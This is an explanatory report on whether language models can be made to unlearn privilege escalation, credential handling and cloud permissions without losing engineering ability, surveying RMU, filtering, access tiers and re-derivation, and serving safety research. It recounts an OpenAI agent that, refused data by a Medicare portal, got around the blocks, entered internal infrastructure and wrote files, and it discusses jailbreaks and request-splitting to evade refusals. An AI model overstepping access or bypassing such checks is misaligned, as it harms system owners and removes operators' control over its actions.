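# Can privilege-escalation and credential skills be removed from a language model without harming its software engineering?

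## What the skills are and where ordinary engineering uses them

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it, a good part of which is computer code, manuals and engineers' discussions. Software companies use these models to write and debug programs. Increasingly, the models also work as agents, issuing commands on a real computer, reading the output and choosing the next command. Both this work and breaking into computers require some knowledge of how computers control access.

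This report uses "operations skills" as a name for three skills. *Privilege escalation* means gaining more rights on a computer system than anyone has granted. *Secret handling* means working with the passwords, keys and tokens that prove an identity to a system, which are called credentials or secrets. *Cloud provisioning* means creating and configuring rented servers, storage and networks, along with the permissions that govern them. The question is whether a developer can make a model ignorant of these skills while keeping it good at coding, debugging and reasoning about systems. The difficulty depends greatly on what the skills consist of.

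### Permissions and borrowed rights

Linux is a convenient example because it runs most servers, though Windows and macOS differ in the details. Every account on a Linux machine has a number. Some accounts belong to people, while others exist only for particular applications to use, according to *Users and Groups* from the Linux vendor Red Hat. A group combines several accounts for a common purpose, such as sharing a project's files.

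Each file has an owner and a group, and it carries separate settings for the owner, the group and everyone else. The settings control who may read the file, change it, or execute it, that is, run it as a program. Red Hat's *Managing file system permissions* gives the usual defaults: when an ordinary user creates a file, the owner and the group can read and edit it, everyone else can only read it, and nobody can execute it until someone switches that permission on. (On a directory, "execute" means permission to get at what is inside, which makes for some puzzling error messages.)

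A running program also carries a user's number, which the kernel, the core of the operating system, uses to decide what the program may access. Number 0 belongs to the administrator account, called root. According to the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*, in traditional Unix a program running as root bypasses all of the kernel's permission checks, while every other program is subject to all of them.

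This would be unworkable without exceptions. Ordinary users should be able to change their own passwords, for instance, but the file that holds them is off limits to ordinary users. The traditional solution is a set-user-ID program, which runs with the rights of the program's owner (often root) rather than those of the person who started it. The Linux manual's *credentials(7)* explains that a running program has a "real" user number, which records whose program it is, and an "effective" one, which the kernel uses to check permissions. (The title uses "credentials" for these numbers, not for passwords.) A set-user-ID program can switch its effective number back and forth, so it can use the extra rights for one step and then drop them. If the programmer makes a mistake, whoever runs the program may be able to use those rights for something else.

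Red Hat's *Gaining Privileges* explains two programs that administrators use every day to act as root. The su command prompts for the root password and opens a session as root, while sudo prompts for the user's own password and runs a single command as root. An administrator can limit sudo to particular commands. One of Red Hat's examples lets ordinary users shut down the machine from its own console but run no other command as root.

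The same two mechanisms, set-user-ID programs and sudo, appear in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK lists their abuse under privilege escalation, which covers techniques that adversaries use to gain higher-level permissions. An engineer who uses sudo with authorization relies on the same facts about how users and programs gain permissions, but is not escalating privileges in MITRE's sense.

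Everyday work calls on those facts all the time. An engineer has to:

- find out why a web server gets "permission denied" when it tries to read its own files;
- install a package or a background service that needs root;
- set up a separate account so that a service can run without root;
- write a sudo rule that lets support staff restart one service and nothing else.

Attackers misuse these skills after breaking in. MITRE notes that adversaries can often enter and explore a network without special privileges but need higher ones to achieve their objectives.

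### Secrets

Most applications have to log in to a database, a payment service or some other system. Their credentials may be stored in a configuration file, in a setting passed to the program when it starts, or in a secret manager, a service that supplies credentials to approved programs. Browsers and password managers also store credentials on personal machines. File permissions protect many of these places. For example, most modern Linux systems keep scrambled versions of users' passwords in a file that only root can read by default, according to the section on credential theft in MITRE's catalogue.

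It is good practice for engineers to replace secrets regularly. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, calls this rotation and defines it as updating both the stored secret and the database or service that accepts it. If the engineer updates only one, the application can no longer log in. Masaryk University's *Secrets Management In a Software Development Lifecycle* describes a stricter arrangement, in which the application requests database credentials when it starts and receives a new set for that session, so there is less chance of anyone reusing them.

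Secrets mostly leak in ordinary ways. A programmer pastes a key into the source code for a test and forgets to remove it. Deleting the line later does not help much, because Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, keeps the old version. In its guide, Masaryk University also advises developers to check logs and the terminal's command history, and MITRE's *Credentials In Files* also lists shared files where groups keep their passwords.

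Engineers need credential-handling skills to connect an application to its database without writing the password into the code, rotate a key without an outage, work out why a service can no longer log in, and search a project for keys that someone committed by accident. That last task is close to what a credential thief does. MITRE notes that legitimate credentials give adversaries access, make them harder to detect, and can let them create more accounts.

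### Cloud accounts

A cloud provider rents out computers, storage and networks, which customers create or destroy by sending commands to the provider. A permission system controls these commands too. A *policy* is a document listing which actions an identity may take on which resources. A *role* is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on when a task requires it, much as sudo gives a user root's rights for one command. Many providers let an administrator approve such access for a short period.

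Engineers usually set all this up with *infrastructure as code*, text files that describe the servers, networks and permissions that should exist. A tool compares the files with what exists, lists the differences and then changes the system to match the files. Colleagues can review the files like any other code, and a team can rebuild the whole system from them after a failure. The tool needs a powerful role to make these changes, and a few lines in a file can grant permissions as easily as create a server.

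Typical tasks are setting up a temporary copy of a system for testing, allowing one service to read one storage area, describing a new database and its backups in code, and finding the missing permission that made a deployment fail. An intruder can use the same skill to add roles to an account they control, which MITRE lists as a way of keeping or raising access. They can also use it to run their own work on someone else's machines, commonly cryptocurrency mining. According to MITRE's *Resource Hijacking*, preventive controls do little against this because it abuses ordinary features of the system.

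The command that creates a server may be identical in honest and hostile use, so defenders look at the circumstances. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Modify Cloud Compute Infrastructure* (2025) suggests watching for new servers created by a rarely used account or from an unusual location, and for unexpected changes to their network or permission settings. MITRE's *Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism* recommends limiting each cloud account to the permissions its work requires, a precaution that applies regardless of what the person or program using the account knows.

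### Why anyone wants a model without these skills

One worry is that people will use a model to break into systems they could not have broken into alone, or not as quickly. The current version of MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020) already lists an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure among its examples. The other worry is that an agent working on a harmless task will take access that nobody gave it.

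The second incident happened in Australia on June 18, 2026. During an internal OpenAI test, an agent looking for information about public spending on medicines got into the infrastructure behind a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal had at first denied it some of the information, but the agent "found a way around those blocks", Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records, and said that its models "took actions we did not intend".

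OpenAI noticed the breach on August 11 and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the breach occurred, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). TechRadar also notes that the agent wrote files to an internal server, and that the technical method it used to get in had not become public. The case is a clear example of an agent that was refused access and got in anyway. Without knowing the method, we can only guess whether the agent used privilege escalation or a stolen credential, or whether a model without the operations skills would have stopped when first refused.

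### The vocabulary of removal

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that the model should no longer show what it is meant to forget, and that its performance on unrelated tasks should not change. In practice, a researcher needs two collections of text. The *forget set* represents what the model should lose. For privilege escalation, it might contain accounts of how intruders went from an ordinary login to root. The *retain set* represents what the model should keep, and might contain working code, administrators' manuals and discussions of failed installations.

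The simplest method runs training backwards on the forget set. Ordinary training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. Here the researcher adjusts them to increase the loss on the forget set, while a second term holds the loss on the retain set down. The quantity to minimise is

$$L = L_{\text{retain}} - \lambda \, L_{\text{forget}}$$

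where $\lambda$ sets how hard to push. The retain term matters because, as Barez and colleagues explain, the reversed step on its own tends to wreck unrelated knowledge as well.

*Data filtering* acts earlier, by leaving chosen material out of training so the model never learns from it. A filter might drop every page that teaches readers how to steal cloud keys, but someone still has to decide whether to keep a page on which an administrator explains how such a theft happened and how to prevent the next one. Researchers also use a model trained without the unwanted material as the ideal against which they judge unlearning. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Sree Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "true forgetting" for a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. They consider retraining a large model computationally infeasible, which is the main reason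 to attempt unlearning. The computation is less of an obstacle for a developer who is about to train a new model anyway.

*Adjacent knowledge* is legitimate knowledge that lies close to the forget set, where damage is most likely. If the forget set describes abuses of set-user-ID programs, the manual page on how such programs drop their rights is adjacent, but the syntax of a sorting function is not. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, which introduced a 2024 test of hazardous knowledge with a cybersecurity part (WMDP-Cyber), sorts knowledge by colour. Red is the hazardous material, yellow is material that neighbours it, correlates with it or forms a component of it, and green is what the model should keep. The plan is to remove red by removing yellow, which is awkward for the operations skills because much of the yellow would be documentation that engineers consult every week.

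*Collateral loss* is a decline in wanted abilities caused by removing unwanted ones. For example, after unlearning, a model might still write a correct web application but write an installation script that leaves the files unreadable to the web server. A test of the application alone would miss this. One possible cause is *entanglement*, in which wanted and unwanted abilities rely on the same internal structure in the model. The same structure might help it diagnose a "permission denied" error and spot a program with more rights than it needs. Test scores that show collateral loss don't establish entanglement, because a crude unlearning method could produce the loss without it.

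Removing a skill differs from teaching a model to refuse. In refusal training, the developer trains the model to answer sensitive requests with a fixed response such as "I don't know". The knowledge can remain in place, and a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the refusal) may bring it out. Refusal also depends on something that looks like a bad request. The Medicare agent was asked to look up spending on medicines, which a model should not refuse, so it would have had to refuse later, at one of its own steps.

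The Center for AI Safety presented unlearning in 2024 as removing hazardous knowledge from the model altogether. Sree Shankar and colleagues, however, distinguish suppressed behaviour, weakened internal representations and true forgetting, and they find that no method they reviewed achieves true forgetting. One check is *relearning*, in which a tester trains the model a little more and measures how quickly the ability returns. A fast recovery suggests that much of the ability was still there.

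## The view that the skills can be removed, wholly or in part

People who think removal can work usually start from the claim that most of what attackers know is ordinary computing knowledge, and the rest is a fairly small body of specialised facts and techniques. If that is right, a developer can train a model to lose the specialised part and use a retain set to preserve everything else.

The Center for AI Safety and its collaborators made the best-known version of this case in 2024 with the WMDP benchmark. scasper had already argued in *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023) for models that know only what they need to. In its summary of WMDP, the Center said it wanted models to unlearn hazardous fields "without affecting the AI's general knowledge on other domains". It reasoned that a cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to infect its target, so a model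 that knows little about these components is less useful for building one. Some components also have legitimate uses, so the group wrote its benchmark questions about the mainly offensive ones.

Removal is attractive because it should still work when refusal training fails. In the Center's words, "even if they are jailbroken, unlearned models lack the hazardous knowledge necessary" to help a malicious user. The Center also had some evidence that removing neighbouring knowledge removes the most dangerous knowledge too. In a check that covered only biology, it held back 122 especially sensitive questions, and a model's accuracy on them was close to its accuracy on the public questions both before and after unlearning.

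The argument seems plausible for privilege escalation. An engineer needs to know how a set-user-ID program gains and drops its rights. An intruder also wants to know which programs have exploitable mistakes and how to abuse each one, which most engineers never need to know. It is much harder to identify similar intruder-only knowledge for cloud provisioning, where an intruder with a stolen role can use the same commands as everyone else.

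The Center chose not to unlearn hazardous chemistry knowledge because it was unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. It did apply unlearning to cybersecurity, but warned that this could hurt defenders as much as attackers.

### How RMU works

The Center's method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), has become a standard form of the idea. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token (a word or a piece of one) has a long list of numbers attached to it, called its activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU scrambles these numbers on hazardous text and tries to preserve them on everything else. The steps are:

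1. Make two copies of the model. Freeze one as a reference and train the other.
2. Pick a layer, usually an early one. The Center used layer 7 in two of its models and layer 15 in the third.
3. Draw a random direction and keep it fixed from then on.
4. On forget text, train the model so that its activations at the chosen layer move towards a point some distance out in that direction.
5. On retain text, train it so that its activations at the same layer stay close to those of the frozen copy.
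6. Combine the two aims in one loss and repeat. The Center tried 150, 300 and 500 rounds of updates, changing the parameters only in the chosen layer and the two before it.

The forget loss is

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

and the retain loss is

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

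Here $x_f$ is a passage from the forget set $D_{\text{forget}}$, $n_f$ is the number of tokens in it, and $t$ is one of those tokens. The symbols $x_r$, $D_{\text{retain}}$ and $n_r$ mean the same for the retain set. $M_{\text{new}}(t)$ and $M_{\text{old}}(t)$ are the activations at the chosen layer in the trained copy and the frozen copy. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is the random direction, with length 1, and $c$ sets how far out the target lies. The double bars with the small 2s give a squared distance, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over passages. Training minimises

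$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget term has a plus sign here, unlike in the simpler method described earlier. This is because the term measures the distance to a target, and a smaller distance means more scrambling.

The weight $\alpha$ trades forgetting against preservation. A high $\alpha$ heavily penalizes even a small drift on retain text, so the model stays close to the original but may keep more of the hazardous knowledge. Lowering $\alpha$ allows more scrambling, but also more drift on retain text. For Zephyr-7B, a small open model, the Center set $\alpha$ to 1,200. An average squared drift of 0.01 on retain text then adds 12 to the total loss, so the total falls only if the forget loss drops by more than 12.

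A random target can make a model forget because the direction in which activations are steered hardly matters. The Center's first version, CUT, used a "novice-like" direction, as if to make the model think like a beginner. Further experiments showed that the forgetting came from making the activations very large, which apparently leaves the later layers unable to process them.

The retain term protects only what is in the retain set, which matters a lot for the operations skills. The Center had collected a retain set about computing but used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because RMU worked better when the retain text was very different from the forget text. The loss therefore doesn't directly protect a manual page on file permissions. RMU brought WMDP-Cyber scores close to guessing with little loss on a broad knowledge test, but scores on ordinary computer security questions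 also fell sharply. The Center said later methods should address this by making better use of the specialised retain sets, which it published.

Some later work reports more precise removal. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) turned the WMDP cyber texts into questions and answers, then trained a model to do badly on the offensive ones and well on general computing. It reports a large drop on the offensive questions and minimal impact on general computing. *UNBIND* (2026) addresses a similar difficulty to the one here, which is that the code to forget and the code to keep share patterns of computation. Its method alters the model's internal activations while it runs and leaves the parameters unchanged. It cut the reproduction of targeted code by at least 97%, and the models solved at most two fewer problems on one programming test and six fewer on another. But it targeted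 particular pieces of memorised code, which are much easier to remove than a skill.

### Keeping administration and withholding intrusion

A more modest position is that the developer should withhold only the specialised operations skills of building exploits (programs or inputs that turn a flaw into unauthorised control) and chaining separate steps into an intrusion. The model would keep system administration and the ability to find flaws.

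Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made a similar distinction. In a blog post quoted by ITPro, it said it had tried to "differentially reduce" cyber capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company deliberately avoided training that later model on cyber tasks. It distinguishes finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them, and describes exploitation as the step that makes them "material cyber threats".

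Besides leaving out cyber training, Anthropic enforces the line with classifiers, separate checks that watch the model's traffic and block some requests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on testing Opus 5, anyone may use the model to look for flaws in source code, the code programmers write. The classifiers block the same search in compiled binaries, the form in which software usually reaches its users, because attackers are more likely to work from binaries. They also block penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's defences) and exploit generation.

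This rule makes sense for a classifier, which can check what kind of file the user has supplied. It is less convincing as a plan for removing knowledge, since much of the skill of spotting a flaw applies to both kinds of file. Anthropic's rules show where a company would like to draw the line, which isn't evidence that a model's knowledge divides there.

The evidence on chaining exploits is mixed. The commentator thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 5* that the model cannot chain many exploits together as Anthropic's stronger Mythos 5 can, partly because of the training it did not get. The UK AI Security Institute, whose findings Anthropic printed in the same system card, judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once inside. If the Institute is right, avoiding cyber training did not prevent the model from having one of the main skills that partial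 removal is supposed to withhold.

### Different abilities for different users

Another way to reduce the harm from removal is to give the full model to people who need it. The Center for AI Safety proposed this from the start. Everyday users would get the model with the skills removed, while security professionals and other approved users could get the original under strict guidelines. The developer would have to check who its customers are and what they intend to do.

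In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) generalise the idea to *capability profiles*, each a set of abilities suited to a particular deployment. They compare it to least privilege, the principle behind MITRE's advice on limiting cloud accounts. A developer who could switch each of the three operations skills on or off separately would have eight possible profiles. Roland and colleagues build the switches into the model as removable modules during training.

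Anthropic offers different levels of access, though mostly by changing what it blocks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions, Fable 5 with blocks on cybersecurity requests and Mythos 5 without some of those blocks. The headline is a little misleading, since the model still has the capabilities. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access for security work, Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Individuals can apply only for Defense, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation seeking Specialized access.

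Profiles suit skills that few people need. Virologists and professional penetration testers are small enough groups that a company can hope to verify them. But almost every team that runs a server needs someone who can handle permissions, secrets and cloud accounts. If the restricted model is bad at these, a large share of paying customers will apply for the unrestricted one, and the company will have to rely mainly on identity checks to prevent misuse.

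### Where the line would run

The table applies the partial version of this view to eight tasks. Those marked "keep" or "withhold" are easy cases for its supporters, and "disputed" means the same knowledge is routinely used in both software engineering and attacks.

| Task | Where it falls | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find out why a web server cannot read its own files | Keep | Everyday administration |
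| Change a database password without an outage | Keep | Good security practice |
| Write code that sets up a server and lets it read one storage area | Keep | Everyday cloud work |
| Search a project's history for keys committed by accident | Disputed | A thief runs the same search |
| Check whether a sudo rule gives support staff more rights than intended | Disputed | Finding the mistake is most of the way to using it |
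| Work out whether a limited cloud role can lead to an administrator's rights | Disputed | Auditors and intruders ask the same question |
| Turn a flaw in a program that runs as root into a working exploit | Withhold | Specialised, and few engineers need it |
| Take credentials from one machine and use them to cross a network unnoticed | Withhold | Chains several steps into an intrusion |

The sudo rule shows how hard it can be to separate allowed work from blocked work. Because the rule is a line of text in a file, reading it for mistakes looks like code review, which Anthropic allows for everyone, while trying it out on a live machine looks like penetration testing, which Anthropic blocks by default. The engineer needs much the same knowledge for both.

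Even the "withhold" rows are less clear-cut than they look. An earlier help page, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, separates activities with almost no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware, from "high risk dual use" ones, such as exploiting vulnerabilities. Defenders can apply to have the block on exploiting vulnerabilities lifted. Training that removed the skills in the last two rows would also have to preserve the everyday tasks in the "keep" rows.

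### The labelling objection

Someone has to label which text to remove and which to keep before removal can start, and for the operations skills the same page often belongs in both sets. An account of how an intruder exploited a badly written sudo rule teaches the attack, but it also teaches administrators not to write such rules.

RMU's loss shows what goes wrong. Suppose a passage appears equally often in both sets, and suppose training can move its activations freely. The forget term pulls them towards $c\,\mathbf{u}$ and the retain term pulls them back to where they started. The total is smallest at

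$$M_{\text{new}}(t) = \frac{c\,\mathbf{u} + \alpha\, M_{\text{old}}(t)}{1 + \alpha}$$

which is a fraction $1/(1+\alpha)$ of the way from the old activations to the target. With $\alpha$ at 1,200, that is less than a tenth of one per cent, so the passage survives almost untouched. If the passage is only in the forget set, the retain term does not protect it directly at all. Either way, the person doing the labelling has decided the outcome, and the method has not found a way to separate the attack from the lesson.

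One reply is to label passages by how much they would help someone carry out an attack, not by topic. For its cyber forget set, the Center for AI Safety searched GitHub by keyword, had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive content, and kept only those that scored 9 or higher. The model was meant to give low scores to text that discussed attacks without enough detail to carry one out, so a general account of the sudo incident would probably stay out of the forget set.

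This is a reasonable rule, but the Center did not test it on the hard cases. Its search terms for the forget set include firmware extraction, network sniffing and evading detection, but not privilege escalation, credentials or cloud accounts. Its terms for the retain set include "operating systems" and "systems programming", which would bring up a lot of writing about permissions.

Labelling can also take less of experts' time than it might seem. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) found that forget sets written by language models worked for unlearning, though somebody still has to decide what the models should write about.

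Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, handle mixed pages better by labelling individual tokens. They wanted models that were bad at medicine but still good at biology, so they trained a small classifier to mark medical tokens. It used the text on both sides of each token, since a word like "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security. During training, they either hid the marked tokens or let the model read them without learning to predict them. When models were equally bad at medicine, filtering tokens had harmed biology less than dropping whole documents. They also found that a poor classifier can still filter usefully if it errs towards marking too much, given enough training.

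For the sudo incident, a developer could cut the few lines that spell out the abuse and keep the explanation and the fix. But it is unclear how much of the skill this would remove. Medicine has a large vocabulary of its own, whereas an attack on a sudo rule uses the same words as a correct rule, and the fix sometimes reveals the attack.

Roland and colleagues reply instead that many of the labels can be missing. They labelled only half of their training data and let the unlabelled half update the whole model, including the modules. With the modules switched off, the model did as well on the removed subjects as ordinary training would after 60% of a full run. The figure was 85% when they filtered out only the labelled material, so their method removed more. They tentatively attribute this to *absorption*: once labelled examples have made a module specialise in a subject, similar unlabelled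 text mostly changes that module too.

This helps with pages that nobody has labelled. It is less clear that it helps with pages that two careful people would label differently, because those pages resemble material both inside and outside the module. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when the unwanted abilities overlap substantially with the wanted ones, clean separation "may be impossible regardless of method".

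## The view that these are the same skills as engineering

Researchers building a method to separate overlapping abilities warned that separating them may be impossible. Others consider such overlap normal in computing. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that defensive and offensive work "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques". According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), the coding skills that developers train for "straightforwardly translate to both identifying and exploiting vulnerabilities". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building "a computer that can't be used for bad things".

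Behind these statements are three arguments, and they need different evidence:

- **Identity of method:** administrators and intruders take the same steps, and only authorisation separates them.
- **Re-derivation:** a model that reasons well about systems can work out a missing skill from what it still knows.
- **Lookup:** an agent can read the manual while it works.

### A service that cannot read its password

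Suppose a company moves its ordering service to a new cloud server. The service starts, tries to fetch the password for its database, and stops. The log contains a line saying that access was denied. A competent engineer would go through roughly these steps:

1. *Find out which identity the program runs as.* There are two answers. On the server it runs under a Linux account, but to the cloud provider it presents a role. The refusal came from the provider, so the role is the one that matters. It turns out that whoever built the new server gave it a new role.
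2. *Find out what that identity may do.* The role's policy lets it write logs and read one storage area. It doesn't mention secrets, and the provider refuses anything that no policy allows.
3. *Find the secret.* The password is in the provider's secret manager. The engineer checks that the service is asking for it under the right name, which doesn't require seeing the password itself.
4. *Find a role that could grant access.* The old server's role can read the secret, but it also has rights that the service no longer needs. The deployment tool's role can edit policies.
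5. *Change the policy.* The engineer adds a few lines to the infrastructure files so that the new role can read this one secret. A colleague reviews them, the deployment tool applies them, and the engineer restarts the service.

An intruder who has taken over the same server and wants the database has almost the same questions. MITRE groups the early ones under "discovery", which includes reading logs and identifying the current user. MITRE's *Permission Groups Discovery* (2017) describes adversaries looking up which users and groups have elevated permissions. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1555.006 Cloud Secrets Management Stores Mappings* notes that an intruder with enough privileges may be able to request credentials from a secret manager, as the service does. For the last step, MITRE's *Additional Cloud Roles* gives the example of an adversary updating access policies.

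| Engineer's step | Matching concept in an intrusion | Likely failure of a model without the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the account and role | Discovering the current user | Checks the Linux account, finds nothing wrong and misses the cloud role |
| Read the role's permissions | Discovering permission groups | Mistakes a missing permission for a network fault |
| Locate the secret | Finding a store of credentials | Searches the server's files, or asks someone to paste the password into the code |
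| Find a role that could grant access | Discovering privileged accounts | Doesn't realise that the deployment tool can edit policies |
| Change the policy | Adding permissions to a controlled account | Gives up, or grants far more than the service needs |

These failures are inferred from how the task works, not measured. Losing cloud provisioning would probably do the most damage, since every step except finding the password depends on understanding roles and policies. Losing secret handling would mainly make the password harder to find.

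A model that had lost only privilege escalation might still finish the repair, but badly. It could give the service a role that can read every secret in the account, because it wouldn't understand what an intruder could do with that role. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without a detailed understanding of vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them in new situations.

### When only authorisation differs

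The example is quite strong evidence that misusing permissions involves the same methods as engineering. According to MITRE's *Valid Accounts*, intruders who have obtained real credentials sometimes choose not to use malware or special tools. In a related practice, called "living off the land", intruders use programs that are already on the machine. The *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL*, issued by several governments' cyber agencies, says this can hide them among typical system and network activity. *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land Techniques*, a page about the guidance from the American cyber agency CISA, says that weak defences make it difficult for administrators to tell malicious activity from legitimate behaviour, even in organisations with mature security.

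Those administrators can examine activity across a whole network, but a model usually receives only one request and whatever the user says about it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a fraudulent email leads the recipient to a harmful page or attachment. The email can look like any message about a deadline, and the model that writes it is never shown the page. In the deployment example, "which roles can read this secret?" is the same question whoever asks it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) adds that an attacker can break a clearly harmful request into mundane technical questions, none of which a provider would want its model to refuse.

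One objection is that two tasks can share the same steps without requiring all the same skills. The engineer knows the company's network and has one fault to repair. The intruder has to work out what is there, choose among many accounts and avoid setting off alarms. This takes some extra skill, which a developer might try to withhold. But that skill is mostly choosing and ordering ordinary actions, so a model that can plan a long debugging session already has a good part of it.

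The argument is much weaker for exploits. MITRE lists both misconfigurations and software vulnerabilities among the common routes to higher permissions, but exploiting each takes different knowledge. An engineer who can fix a badly written policy may not know how to use a memory error to take control of a program.

*CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models handle requests that could serve attack or defence, divides each of 430 tasks into security analysis, proof of concept and exploit. One task concerns an old flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites. The analysis explains that bad error handling could make the program write outside its allotted memory. The proof of concept makes PHP crash, which shows that the flaw is real. An exploit would go further, for example by gaining unauthorised access. Engineers often need the analysis and can use a crash to check a repair, so only the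 exploit stage is a good candidate for removal.

Models have also shown this gap. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares two Anthropic models on flaws in the Firefox browser. The older model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181. The weakness of Opus 4.6 at exploitation is hard to reconcile with the claim that exploit building and engineering are one skill, though it leaves open whether a better engineer would acquire the missing ability anyway.

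### Working the skill out again

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) explains re-derivation with an example about animals. Suppose a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. If a developer deletes "tiger", the model still has "cat", "big" and "striped", so anyone can restore the concept by describing a big striped cat. To prevent this, the developer would have to delete those simpler concepts too, which would weaken the model's understanding of zebras because it relies on "big" and "striped".

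Privilege escalation draws on facts that every systems programmer should know. For example, a set-user-ID program runs with its owner's rights, the user who starts it can often influence its input, and programmers sometimes handle input carelessly. A model that knows these facts needs only a short inference to reach the idea of privilege escalation, although turning that idea into a working exploit can still take a great deal of specialised knowledge.

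The gap between engineering and misusing permissions is smaller. Working out whether a limited role can lead to administrator rights is largely a search through what the role can change, what each change would then allow, and so on. A model that can read policies and follow a chain of consequences should be able to do this even if it has never read an account of an intrusion.

Barez and colleagues give a general reason to expect this. A piece of knowledge can be fairly localised, but a capability arises from many pieces working together, so harmless pieces can combine into a harmful ability. They want tests of unlearning to check whether models can reconstruct exploits from basic programming concepts. Their argument is a reason to test for such reconstruction, but it doesn't show that it happens.

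Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits. They attribute this skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at patching. Some of its exploits gained higher privileges on Linux. Many of the flaws were previously unknown, so the model can't simply have remembered them.

*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) offers a rival explanation. It openly guesses that Mythos was the first model to receive serious reinforcement learning on cyberattacks, meaning that it practised them and was rewarded when they succeeded. Attacks suit this kind of training because a computer can often check whether one worked. Anthropic is in a much better position to know what it trained on, but "not explicitly" doesn't rule out relevant training, since ordinary coding practice can include a lot of work on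 bugs.

Even if Anthropic's account is right, it supports only part of the argument. A model that isn't trained on cyber tasks can still learn from the internet's writing about security, and Carlini and colleagues don't report excluding that writing. Mythos Preview may have combined information about exploits from its training data with better reasoning. The same caution applies to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says improved at cyber tasks without training on them.

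A cleaner test would use several models of increasing general ability, all trained without intrusion material. The researchers would first confirm that none of the models could answer questions about that material, then give them intrusion tasks on an isolated machine with no web access or documentation. If models can re-derive the missing skills, success on these tasks should rise with general ability. If coding scores rise while intrusion scores stay near zero, the re-derivation argument fails, at least for models of that strength.

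Some intrusion text will get past any filter, so a model that appears to reason its way to an attack may be recalling one. Researchers could reduce that problem by inventing a permission system that no document describes and asking the models to find its dangerous roles. If the models succeeded, that would be good evidence that they can re-derive how permissions are misused, but little evidence that they can re-derive exploits, which depend on the peculiarities of real software.

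### Looking it up

Lookup needs less from the model, because someone else supplies the missing knowledge. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning" and write it roughly as

$$M(\hat X) \approx \hat M(\text{prompt} + \hat X)$$

where $M$ is the original model, $\hat M$ is the model after unlearning, and $\hat X$ is the material it was supposed to lose. With the right text in the prompt, the altered model answers much as the original did. This would apply even to perfect unlearning, since a model that never saw a subject can still learn about it from the text in front of it. The paper argues from examples and reports no experiment, so the formula states a claim that still needs testing.

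Agents make the claim more plausible. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) points out that an agent's tools come with their own documentation, so a developer can add a tool without changing the model. Cloud providers publish manuals for their permission systems, and many Linux machines have manuals installed. An agent whose knowledge of how secret managers work had been removed could look up the relevant page, find which permission the service lacked, and continue the repair.

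If a model can regain the removed skills by reading documentation, it may remain a good engineer, only slower. This weakens one objection to removal, but it should also worry supporters, because removal would then offer little protection. Removal is worth doing only if documentation helps engineers more than it helps intruders.

That might happen for exploits, because ordinary manuals explain how to configure a program, not how to take control of it, and a published account of an exploit may assume a lot of background. It is hard to see how it would happen with misused permissions, because anyone, including an attacker, can learn how to grant a role from the same page.

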